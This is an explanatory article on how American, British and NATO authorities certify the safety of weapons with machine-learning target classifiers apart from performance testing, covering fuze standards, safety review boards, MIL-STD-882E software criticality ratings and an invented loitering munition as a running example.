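# Safety certification of machine-learning-based autonomous weapons separate from performance testing

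## Safety certification and performance testing as two separate questions

Safety certification of a weapon is a formal finding by a military authority that the weapon's hazards are controlled well enough for people to store, carry, launch and work near it. Performance testing measures whether the weapon does its intended job, for example whether a missile reaches its stated range, finds the target and destroys it. In the United States and some allied states, test organisations run the trials, while boards of specialists outside the programme office developing the weapon are responsible for safety.

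The division between safety certification and performance testing was developed for explosives, mechanical parts and software that programmers wrote line by line. Some newer weapons select targets with machine-learning software trained on data, which makes mistakes that nobody can list in advance. It is unclear whether a safety board can reach its own finding about such a weapon or can only agree with the testers' scores.

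American policy separates safety certification from testing, at least in name. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as 3000.09, makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing standards for "developmental testing, safety certification, and reliability assessment" of autonomous weapons. The passage does not specify how far any of the three may rely on another.

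### Hazards, mishaps and autonomous weapons

The American vocabulary of weapon safety comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. For example, a detonator that stray current can set off is a hazard, and an explosion it causes in a ship's magazine is a mishap. Risk combines the severity of a mishap and its probability.

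A hazard control, which the standard calls a "mitigation measure", removes a hazard or, if that isn't possible, makes the mishap less severe or less likely. The standard ranks controls from most to least effective: designing the hazard out, altering the design to reduce the risk, adding a device that interrupts the mishap, providing warnings, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Where a mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, engineers should avoid relying on this last group alone.

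The word "unintentional" is important in the definition of a mishap because weapons are built to cause death and damage. Harm to an enemy tank is the intended result, but harm to a farm lorry that the weapon mistook for a tank is harder to classify. Directive 3000.09 calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force on people or things that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The safety standard has moved in the same direction. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates Change 1, which made civilian harm a defined term and a source of design requirements, according to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). Whether a wrong target counts as a safety failure, a performance failure or both needs separate discussion.

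Both documents treat some risk as compatible with safety. The 2012 text describes system safety as the pursuit of acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". The Department of Defense's directive states that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk to its lowest possible level by never engaging a target. The definition of safety therefore already includes the need for the weapon to work, which limits how much safety anyone may demand.

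The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition still applies when an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Neither kind of weapon requires machine learning. Hall (2017), an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the American military has for decades had defensive systems that use lethal force autonomously, such as the Phalanx gun on warships. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from explicit rules that somebody wrote. A typical example is a network that labels camera images after training on many thousands of labelled pictures.

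### The fuze

The two questions are most separate in a missile's fuze. According to *MIL-HDBK-757, Military Handbook* (1994), a fuze keeps the munition safe in storage, handling and launch, arms it once it senses the conditions of real use, and fires it at the right point. The safe-and-arm device performs the first two functions. In a common design, a small, sensitive charge has to set off a larger, less sensitive one, and a physical barrier called the interrupter sits between them. If the small charge goes off early, the interrupter stops the detonation.

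Redington (2024) recalls in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army presentation, that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on a single safety mechanism and were prone to going off unintentionally. Second World War fuzes introduced the requirement for two independent environments before arming. MIL-STD-1316, the American design standard for fuzes, keeps that idea. A fuze needs at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintentional arming by itself. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one of those conditions must arise after the munition has begun to move. For example, a crate that falls off a truck may reproduce the jolt of a launch, but it will not also reproduce the airflow.

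The standard also sets numbers. They appear in full in *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition, and Redington's slides give the same limits from the standard for munitions launched from a tube:

| Phase | Unintended arming, at most | Unintended functioning, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
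| From tube exit to a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

None of the criteria in the table involves a target. A fuze that never fired would therefore meet all of them, and a missile that hit everything it was aimed at could still fail the first.

Engineers reach these figures largely by calculation, usually with fault tree analysis, which diagrams how individual faults could combine to cause an unwanted event. For independent faults with probabilities A and B, the probability of the event is AB if both faults must occur and A + B − AB if either is enough. Two independent locks that each fail once in a thousand times therefore fail together once in a million, which explains the demand for independent features. The inputs come from conservative engineering judgement and reference handbooks more than from a factory's quality record, since the main purpose is to show that no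 single fault can defeat the design. Redington adds that a calculation resting on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the purpose of the analysis. He distinguishes fault tree analysis, which gives the probability of unintended function, from reliability analysis, which gives the probability of intended function.

A fuze can meet the safety definition of "armed" and still be too unreliable for use in a warhead. Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, quotes the definition from revision F of the standard, the edition that *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2023) revalidated. A fuze with an interrupter counts as armed once the barrier's position would let the detonation through at a rate of 0.5 percent or more, at 95 percent confidence. At that threshold, about 199 in 200 fuzes would not fire, which a performance test would count as failure.

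### Three senses of "separate"

People who say that safety certification is separate from performance testing may mean any of three things. These are easy to confuse because the fuze satisfies all three fairly well.

Separate certification may mean a separate authority, where different people certify and test the weapon and neither group reports to the manager who wants it delivered. It may mean a separate pass criterion, so that the weapon can pass one examination and fail the other, as the table of fuze limits allows. Or it may mean separate evidence, so that the safety finding would still stand without any record of how often the weapon hit its target.

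Certification can easily differ from performance testing in its authority, criterion or evidence without differing in all three. If an independent board approves a weapon because it struck the correct target in 98 percent of trials, the authority is separate, but the criterion and evidence are those of the performance test. A programme office that draws its own fault tree has a safety criterion and safety evidence but no independent judge.

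Evidence of safety and evidence of performance were never completely separate, even for fuzes. *MIL-STD-1316E* calls for verifying the failure rate "to the extent practical by test and analysis", and the Department of Defense's system safety standard lets engineers verify a hazard control by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. The presentation *Fuze and ISD Qualification* sets out a standard sequence of tests, with quantities, that the safety boards of the Army, Navy and Air Force regard as the acceptable minimum. Much of this testing does not measure performance, though. A trial that puts a fuze through the stresses of its service life and then checks that it is still safe produces no data on whether the weapon hits its target.

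Hall describes a closer connection. He writes that in the joint review of weapons that more than one service may use, a weapon's mission attributes and performance parameters must be addressed as the basis for its safety endorsement. A traditional board that works this way therefore has performance information: it knows what the weapon is supposed to do and how well. This is still a weaker dependence than basing the safety finding on the hit rate.

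Separate evidence was possible for the fuze mostly because of its architecture. In *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, Janow (2012), who chaired the Army's fuze safety board, described a draft rule that the control and operation of safety features must be functionally isolated from the munition's other processes. This isolation lets a board leave the guidance computer out of its review. Where isolation is technically impossible, anything entangled with the safety features, including software, becomes part of the fuzing system and must meet the fuze standard. The designer must also explain the exception to the review authority.

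### What "probabilistic" means

The fuze limits are themselves probabilities, so safety engineering does not require certainty. The usual worry that learned components are probabilistic may still be valid, depending on which of three different things "probabilistic" means.

Some software gives different outputs for the same input, because it draws random numbers or because its result depends on which parallel process finishes first. Engineers can study this by running one input many times and counting how often each output occurs.

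A frozen network is one whose training has ended and whose internal numbers no longer change. It is deterministic in the sense that the same image produces the same label every time, apart from small rounding differences on some processors. But it mislabels some share of images, and nobody can say in advance which ones. Let e(x) = 1 if the network is wrong on input x and 0 if it is right, and let p(x) be the share of inputs in use that are x. The error rate is then the sum of p(x)e(x) over all inputs. The software fixes e, so all of the chance is in p, which depends on the conditions of use. Suppose a network mislabels 1 percent of vehicles in summer and 10 percent in snow. If snow makes up 5 percent of its work, the overall error rate is 1.45 percent. If snow makes up half, the same software has an error rate of 5.5 percent. If the network mislabels a picture, showing it the same picture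 again will produce the same mistake.

The remaining sense covers systems that keep learning in service. Here e itself changes, so a test result describes an earlier version of the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) states that learning after validation nullifies the validation. Under its precepts, an operator should be able to switch learning off, and newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it.

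The same guide uses the phrase "unpredictable, nondeterministic behavior", which is understandable but obscures the fact that a frozen network can be unpredictable and still deterministic. This case matters most for separating certification from testing. Designers can often remove run-to-run variation, and a rule can forbid learning in the field, but no comparable instruction removes a frozen network's errors. The most direct way to estimate how often those errors occur is to run the network on many inputs and count them, which closely resembles a performance test.

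### An example munition

The running example is an invented anti-vehicle loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that leaves a launch tube, circles over an area and dives on a target when it finds one. It has a safe-and-arm device of the kind described above. A geofence compares its position with a boundary that the operator drew before launch, and a timer ends the search after a set number of minutes. Both are short conventional programs. An abort link lets the operator call off an attack by radio while the signal holds. A camera feeds a target classifier, a frozen network trained to tell armoured vehicles from everything else. If the classifier identifies an armoured vehicle with a high enough score, the munition attacks without asking the operator for approval. The munition is an autonomous weapon under directive 3000.09, and the classifier is its only learned component.

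The board can leave the classifier out when it calculates the risk of an explosion near the launch crew. Redington calls this technique pruning the fault tree. If a complicated branch, such as a software-controlled trigger, can cause harm only when a simple and reliable safeguard also fails, the analyst assigns the branch a failure probability of 100 percent and stops analysing it. Even if the classifier reported a tank in every frame from the moment it was switched on, the locks in the safe-and-arm device would still hold until the munition was at a safe distance, and the fuze limits would apply as they would to any other missile.

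Another hazard is that the weapon strikes a bus in the middle of the search area. By then the safe-and-arm device has released its locks, as it should have. The bus is inside the boundary and the timer has not run out. The abort link helps only if the operator sees the mistake in time and the radio works. If the board assumes here that the classifier always fails, then the weapon attacks every bus it sees, and no board would certify that. The board needs a better-founded figure or argument about how often the classifier is wrong, and anyone would look for it first in the record of the performance trials.

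## How weapon safety boards review a system

American weapon safety boards began after a series of accidents in which munitions killed the people working beside them. The aircraft carrier USS Oriskany caught fire on 26 October 1966, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command (NHHC). A flare had ignited by accident, and 44 men died. On 29 July 1967, a rocket fired accidentally on the flight deck of USS Forrestal, and the resulting fire set off bombs. Cox (2017) reports in *H-008-6* that the disaster killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft.

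The Navy's standing review body is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. According to *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), a briefing from the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, the Navy office that runs the board, the Navy set it up in 1968 in response to the carrier mishaps. A ship carries its weapons, fuel and crew together, and the crew has nowhere to go if something explodes. The briefing also notes that people differ on how much risk is acceptable, which is a good reason not to leave the judgement to one programme manager who has a deadline to meet.

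The Air Force had acted earlier. According to the current rules for its Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board (Department of the Air Force, 2025), the Pentagon asked the services in 1964 about the safety of their conventional weapons. A disaster at Bien Hoa air base in Vietnam in May 1965 made the matter urgent, and by September the Air Force had a munitions safety group.

In all of these accidents, the weapons harmed their own side before anyone had aimed them at a target. The boards' procedures still reflect that history. They cover storage, handling, carriage and launch thoroughly, with much less detail on what a weapon does once it is well away from the people who fired it.

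### Who sits on the boards

The Navy's ordnance safety office provides the chair and secretariat of the Navy board. The other members come from the fleet, the Naval Safety Center, the bomb disposal specialists, the Navy's environmental health centre, and the commands that buy ships, aircraft and Marine Corps equipment. No operational test organisation appears on the 2005 membership chart.

Two technical panels, one for software and one for fuzes, examine a system in detail before the full board meets. According to a 2011 presentation to the NDIA, the American defence industry's association, the fuze panel lets specialists go deeper into a design than the board could and reduces the time the board needs. The software panel works on the same principle. For a complicated program, the full board therefore relies mostly on the panels' findings.

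The Air Force board has 14 voting members, each from a different command or agency, and seven make a quorum. The chair comes from the Air Force Safety Center and must be a colonel or higher, or a civilian of equivalent grade. Members try to agree unanimously. If they can't, they decide by open majority vote, and the chair votes only to break a tie. A member on the losing side may attach a minority report to the minutes.

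The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which runs the service's operational trials, holds one of the 14 votes. The office that normally writes the board's safety studies is also part of a testing organisation, the 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base, and its technical director serves as the board's executive secretary. The Air Force board is therefore independent of the office developing the weapon but not of the people who test weapons. This hardly matters for a fuze, because the test wing's engineers are checking locks rather than defending a hit rate. For a target classifier, however, the same institution could produce both the trial scores and the safety study that cites them.

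Board members must be experts in munitions and in their own command's procedures. They can call in advisers, who don't vote, and the chair may postpone a review if the advice available is inadequate. The rules require the organisers to invite only one kind of adviser, medical staff, when an item contains chemical agents, depleted uranium or another biomedical hazard. There is no similar requirement for machine learning, so a board reviewing its first learned component would get a specialist only if a member recognised the need.

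The Army Weapon System Safety Review Board assesses whole systems, and separate Army boards certify fuzes and ignition systems.

### Joint reviews

Many weapons serve more than one branch of the armed forces, and separate reviews could produce conflicting demands. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), Manual 5000.69, implements the instruction of the same number. It requires the service boards to review such weapons together and produce one set of findings. The joint review runs alongside the services' own procedures rather than adding another layer of review. The joint software safety authorities and their counterparts for fuzes and ignition systems can contribute to it. Both groups consist of the services' existing panels meeting together.

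The manual requires a joint review before fielding and operational use, and encourages earlier ones at design reviews, before flight tests, before troops try the weapon and at the decision on full production. Hall writes that initial safety assurance should be complete before a programme enters engineering and manufacturing development. That timing makes sense for an interrupter or a battery, because an engineer can judge its design from drawings. The behaviour of a network is not settled while it still lacks its final training data, so an early review can cover only the plan.

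### One weapon through the process

Suppose the Army and the Air Force both want the anti-vehicle loitering munition. The programme's safety lead first contacts a coordinator in the service leading the purchase. The coordinator consults the other service and decides whether the weapon needs a joint review, whether the boards will meet in person, by video or by correspondence, and whether the fuze and software authorities must meet first. Complexity, urgency and secrecy affect the choice.

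The programme submits a safety data package at least 45 days before the review and sends slides summarising it two weeks before the review. Representatives of the boards give their comments by the day of the review, when a draft letter of findings is due. The chairs of the boards then sign the final version.

The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) describes what developers submit to the boards. The package starts with the purpose of the review and the findings of earlier reviews. It describes the hardware, including every explosive component and safety device, and explains the weapon's operation in order from storage to target. It then lists the hazards, the analyses used to assess them (including fault trees), the hazard controls and the remaining risk. A section on testing follows, and then certificates from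 outside bodies on matters such as airworthiness, radio interference with explosives, transport and the law of war. The programme manager should agree to the package before it goes to the boards, so the developer assembles the main body of evidence that outsiders judge.

The guide illustrates a test entry with an invented weapon called the Advanced Hell Freeze Over Missile System. In the example, testers held two missiles with inert warheads in a fuel fire. One rocket motor ruptured and stayed in the fire pit, and the other took off and landed 1,000 feet away. Like most fuze trials, the test did not measure accuracy.

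Software gets much less space. The guide calls for a brief description of what the software does, its version number, and logic diagrams where electronics or software are critical to safety. Detailed software evidence goes to the software authorities, and the package then lists their open findings. A logic diagram of the munition's geofence is informative because it shows the rule that blocks an attack if the position lies outside the boundary. A diagram of the classifier would show layers of arithmetic but not why it might classify a bus as an armoured vehicle. A reviewer would instead want a description of the training pictures, the conditions they cover and the error rate in each condition. The guide, which dates from 2014, doesn't call for any of these.

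The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), says on its web page *System Safety Engineering* that it is imperative to develop the discipline further as autonomy, artificial intelligence and complex software spread. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, a presentation by an Army engineer (Schumeg, 2022), lists more specific tasks, including developing new methods for analysing and certifying training data.

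It is unclear whether a board has to examine the classifier. The Air Force board's remit covers guidance components, including seekers and their control logic, but only for directing a munition from its launcher to safe separation, the point at which it can no longer endanger the launching platform. The classifier operates after that point. Another clause covers every component that detects a target and sends the signal to initiate the warhead. That wording fits older devices such as proximity sensors, which detect a nearby object without identifying it. It would also cover the classifier on a natural reading, since the munition attacks when the classifier reports an armoured vehicle. A programme office that wanted a narrow review could still cite the guidance clause.

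### Power to stop a weapon

The Navy board either concurs with a design or doesn't, and it adds recommendations. The programme manager must reply with the actions taken or planned. In the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)*, one of the board's member organisations similarly says that it makes recommendations to the systems commander or programme executive. If a hazard remains, an official in the acquisition chain accepts the risk, with more senior officials responsible for greater dangers. The board's role is formally advisory, but its refusal to concur has practical force because a more senior official may have to accept a risk that the Navy's own experts have declined to endorse.

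In the Air Force, the Chief of Safety holds something closer to a veto, because no new conventional munition may enter the inventory without the chief's certification. The board makes a recommendation to the chief. A certificate from another service or a foreign government doesn't replace the Air Force's own review, although a joint review may satisfy the requirement. The board won't recommend operational use until the handling manuals are available, the radio-hazard certificate has arrived and every action it assigned is closed. If a certified weapon's safety design later fails, the board can recommend withdrawing the certificate.

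The board's veto is limited in practice. Once the chair has approved the board's minutes, they count as interim certification, and commanders may proceed "at risk" while the paperwork goes to the Chief of Safety. Two headquarters offices, one for acquisition and one for logistics, have 30 days to object, and if they don't respond, they are treated as having approved. The chief can overrule either an approval or a refusal by the board.

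In November 2025 the Chief of Safety issued a guidance memorandum that changed some of these rules. It expires on 13 November 2026, or sooner if a revised instruction replaces it. It requires analysis of inadvertent warhead detonation for every Air Force munition that the board covers, but has no similar requirement for attacks on the wrong target. It also states that the board's safety analysis is not a legal review, which every weapon must have separately.

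The board now has exclusive authority to assign the probability of a hazard in the munition itself, whatever precautions exist at a higher level. For example, if the board finds that a bomb will detonate prematurely once in a million uses, an aircraft programme may argue that a fatal accident is less likely than that because its procedures keep people at a distance. But the programme may not change the one-in-a-million figure without the chair's written agreement.

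A board could usefully apply this rule to a learned component. It would set a figure for how often the classifier mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armoured one. Planners could then reduce the danger by sending the munition only to places with little civilian traffic, but they could not claim a lower error rate than the board's. The error rate changes with the conditions of use, so the board would need a separate figure for each set of conditions rather than one for the item.

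The memorandum also creates a faster route for urgent military needs. If a weapon can't get through the normal process in time, the chair can sign a separate memorandum that documents its hazards, gives each a rate of occurrence and identifies the systems and people at risk. Other authorities include those rates in a wider risk analysis, and an operational official decides whether to accept the result. The programme must start pursuing full certification within 180 days or coordinate with the chair. On this route the board assesses how dangerous the design is but doesn't decide whether it is safe enough. New autonomous weapons seem likely to take this route because armies tend to want them quickly, but they are also the weapons for which a defensible rate is hardest to produce at short notice.

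### The Army's materiel release

Before units receive a system, the Army must certify that it is safe, suitable and supportable, in a single decision called materiel release. "Suitable" means that the system meets its requirements and is reliable enough for its missions. "Supportable" means that the Army can maintain it and train people to use it. *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (Werner, 2023) describes a review board on which specialists from different organisations examine the documents for each criterion and decide whether fielding the system presents an acceptable risk. Using a system outside its intended form, fit and function would call for a new evaluation.

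The safety documents include the safety certification and data package, the fuze board's certificate and the formal acceptance of remaining risk. They also include an assessment by the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Army's main test organisation. The same assessment appears under suitability, which concerns whether the system works.

The Army Evaluation Center, which belongs to the same test command, issues a further safety document called the safety confirmation. Schumeg's safety questions include whether the centre has confirmed that the system is safe. The Army therefore treats safety as a separate category but has its testers help assess it. The advantage for a weapon like the loitering munition is that if the classifier attacks a civilian lorry in a trial, people with a duty to comment on safety will learn of it and can't dismiss it as merely a disappointing score. The disadvantage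 is that the safety review loses an assessor who hasn't already seen the performance results.

### The performance testers

Performance testing has its own chain of authority. Developmental testers work with the programme while the design can still change, and they measure whether the weapon meets its specifications. Operational testers later give the weapon to ordinary troops in realistic conditions and report whether it is effective and suitable for combat. Each service has an operational test organisation outside the programme office.

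The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983, sits above them. Federal law requires the director to report to the secretary of defense and to Congress on whether a major weapon's operational trials were adequate and what they showed. A major programme can't move beyond low-rate production until the director has delivered that report. Production can go ahead even after a bad report, so the director, like the Navy's safety board, can mostly just alert people who have the power to act on a problem.

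In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the office did redundant work that the law didn't require. The director's legal duties and the services' own test organisations stayed in place, but the cut left fewer people outside the services who could question a test plan before the trials or dispute the interpretation of the results afterwards.

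Hegseth's order didn't concern the safety boards, and it would have little effect on their reviews of traditional munitions. It affects a board more when the board takes a classifier's error rate from operational trials, because someone has to check whether those trials included enough snow, buses and burnt-out vehicles, and fewer people outside the services now have that job.

### Where test results enter the safety case

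Under the Department of Defense's guide, test data goes in the testing section of the joint safety package, which should summarize the "Qualification and performance tests that substantiate the level of design safety". The relevant tests are those that support the package's conclusions about hazard-reducing features. The Department of the Air Force uses almost the same words for its own studies and also requires evaluations to draw on data from engineering, development and operational testing.

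For most components, this wording excludes tests that don't bear on a hazard control. A trial of the munition's range stays out of the package, while a trial of the timer belongs in it because the timer limits how long the munition can search. The classifier's whole test record also belongs in the package. Its ability to reject a bus is itself a hazard control, and the test that substantiates this ability is a count of how often it tells buses from armoured vehicles. The performance score therefore becomes the safety evidence without any breach of the rules.

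A board can still interpret the score differently. Werner describes Army-funded research by two companies on measuring the safety of machine-learning models. One of the example products is a "safety score", which weights each of the four possible results of a yes-or-no classifier (a correct yes, a correct no, a false yes and a false no) by the risk it carries.

Suppose two classifiers each examine 500 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones. The first wrongly flags 10 civilian vehicles and misses 40 armoured ones, while the second wrongly flags 40 and misses 10. Both are 95 percent accurate. If each wrongly flagged civilian vehicle adds ten penalty points and each missed armoured vehicle adds one, the first classifier scores 140 points and the second 410. A safety board should prefer the first, although a performance tester who mainly wanted targets destroyed would prefer the second.

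The weighting gives the board its own pass criterion, which is useful, but no separate evidence. Both scores come from the same 1,000 vehicles, so if those vehicles were easier to recognise than the ones in a real war, both will be wrong.

Testing also depends on safety review. The Air Force generally needs its safety board's approval before it flies an uncertified munition on one of its aircraft for a test. At that stage, the board decides whether the munition is safe for air and ground crews in a controlled test environment, which it can do without knowing how well the weapon finds targets. This early approval is probably the clearest remaining example of a safety finding that does not depend on performance.

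### Britain and NATO

British practice relies more on argument. The team responsible for a munition prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the munition is safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A review panel for ordnance, munitions and explosives then examines it independently of the team. This format suits a learned component better than a fixed template does, because the team has to explain why its evidence supports the claim. For the classifier, the team would have to argue that the test pictures resemble the places where the munition will fly. However, a panel without machine-learning expertise may find a fluent argument hard to challenge.

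The Ministry of Defence also has a policy for AI across British defence, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, and published its first part in November 2024. JSP 936 isn't a munitions standard, so a British version of the loitering munition would have to satisfy both it and the ordnance safety process for explosive weapons. Much of the evidence for dependability would come from tests of whether the classifier works, so meeting JSP 936 wouldn't by itself give the ordnance panel evidence independent of those tests.

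NATO publishes shared standards and guidance for munitions, and national authorities apply them. It has no board that certifies munitions for its members. The US Army's fuze board, for example, certifies designs against three NATO agreements, numbered 4157, 4187 and 4497. NATO's general guidance on munitions, AOP-15, covers both safety and suitability for service, so the alliance also links the two more closely than the term "separate certification" suggests.

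The main NATO document on software is AOP-52, *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems*. The Air Force board includes the November 2016 edition, along with MIL-STD-882E, among the 33 documents it has approved for designing and evaluating munitions. Another document on the list covers logic devices in safety features, and a handbook on munition dispensers dates from 1987. None of the 33 titles mentions machine learning or artificial intelligence. A board reviewing the loitering munition today would have to assess its classifier with methods written for software in general.

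## How safety-significant software is rated and checked

The loitering munition's classifier would fall under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard. DeLuca and Vega cite Pentagon Instruction 5000.88, which requires a programme's lead systems engineer to apply the standard's method. Under this method, engineers estimate how likely hardware is to cause a mishap, but for software they work out how much examination it needs.

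### Severity and probability for hardware

Engineers first place each hazard in one of four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partly disabled for life, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could injure someone enough to miss work, or cost at least $100,000. A negligible one would do less harm. Engineers rate environmental damage on a similar scale.

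Engineers then assign a probability level. Under the standard, representative data is generally preferable to judgement, and an appendix includes the numerical limits below as an example. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Level | Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
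| B, Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, F, covers hazards that the designers have eliminated. Training and warnings can't move a hazard to that level, so a hazard that could kill someone never rates below Medium while it exists.

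Suppose a battery fault could start a fatal fire, and an estimated one battery in 500 will do so over a ten-year life. Measured over that life, the hazard is Occasional and the risk is High. If the programme measures per year of storage instead, the rate is one in 5,000, and the same battery's hazard is Remote and its risk Serious. The appendix lets a programme count per item, per firing, per flight hour or per year, and the standard requires the programme to document its choice.

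### Why software gets no probability

According to the standard, determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on historical data, because software is generally specific to one application.

Batteries from one production line vary slightly and age, so testing a sample can estimate their failure rate. But a programming error is present in every copy of the software from the start. For example, a geofence that miscalculates boundaries crossing the 180th meridian would fail every time in one part of the Pacific and never in Europe, so its failure rate would depend on where the army used it.

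The same is true of a frozen network, except that an engineer can find the meridian error by reading the code.

### Control categories and the criticality index

The standard uses the degree of control that software has over a hazard instead of probability. Engineers break the system into functions and work out what would happen if each one failed, ran at the wrong time, ran out of order or responded badly. They then give each safety-significant function a software control category. The category and the severity of the possible mishap together determine the software criticality index, which appears in the last four columns of this table.

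| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect a failure and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
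| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another controller must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

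"Autonomous" has a different meaning here than in directive 3000.09. Twenty lines of code that open a fuel valve belong in category 1 if nothing can catch a failure in time, even though the valve is not an autonomous weapon.

The standard warns that the table does not assess risk, although it resembles the hardware risk matrix. A bad rating in the hardware matrix may mean that the design is unacceptable, whereas a software criticality index of 1 means that engineers must put more effort into analysing and testing the function before anyone judges its risk.

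### The work each index demands

The level of rigour is the set of analysis and verification tasks that an index requires. The standard describes it in one sentence for each index. Smith (2017), a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, complained in the presentation *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide* that programmes often copied those sentences into their safety plans without specifying the work or the evidence it should produce. In *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, LaRue and Ruiz (2025) also found that the analysis required for each level of risk was largely undefined, and proposed borrowing methods from the car industry.

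The details are in a separate 344-page handbook. Programmes found it hard to use, so the services' software safety authorities issued a shorter guide in 2016. This table compares the number of activities in the 2017 revision, as given by Smith, with the standard's requirements.

| Index | Required by the standard | Activities in the 2017 guide | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
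| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety-specific testing | 54 | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety-specific testing | 49 | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety-specific testing | 38 | Medium |
| 4 | Safety-specific testing | 27 | Low |
| 5 | Nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed the rating | None | None |

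Another 49 baseline activities apply at every index, and many of them are needed to determine the index. The developer and the customer can change the list if both approve. Index 1 and index 2 differ by only five activities. One is an analysis of every safety thread, the complete chain of software steps that carries out a safety function.

The last column of the table shows what happens when a programme skips some of the work. If the tasks for an index 1 function are missing or incomplete, the programme must record a High risk, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the software. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment so that a senior official can decide whether to accept the risk.

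If engineers complete the work and find a defect, an optional appendix suggests another way to rate its risk. They count the independent interlocks or human actions that would still prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap, and don't need to estimate how often the defect will occur. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain. Suppose a coding error lets the munition attack outside its boundary, and only the operator's abort command, sent by radio, could stop it. The risk is Serious while the radio works and High if the enemy jams it.

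### Tracing, analysis and testing

A later revision of the guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), gives two aims for software safety work. Engineers should build and test the software with enough rigour to justify confidence in it, and write requirements that address the specific software causes of each hazard.

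Requirements tracing links each hazard to the requirement that controls it, then to the part of the design that meets the requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. For the geofence, the hazard is an attack outside the search area, and the requirement is that the munition must not attack unless its position is inside the boundary. An engineer should be able to point to the lines of code that make this comparison and to the tests that exercise them. Tracing exposes missing safeguards, where a requirement has no code, and functions nobody asked for, where code that affects safety has no requirement. Engineers can't trace requirements into the classifier this way, because no line in it represents the rule that a bus is not an armoured vehicle.

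Analysis of the architecture and design covers how the parts affect each other. Reviewers might notice that the geofence and the classifier share a processor, so a cluttered picture could slow the classifier and delay the boundary check. Moving the geofence to its own processor would solve this, and the standard's appendix lists such physical partitioning as an option.

Before analyzing code, engineers choose the most important functions and modules and decide what to look for. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities rewrote their guide's section on code analysis in 2018, after the Navy asked Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to review the guide.

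In safety-specific testing, testers deliberately introduce faults. They might give the geofence an impossible position, cut off its satellite signal or make its clock jump, then check that it still blocks an attack. They repeat some or all of the tests after the software changes. The geofence could pass all of these tests on a bench even if the munition never found a target.

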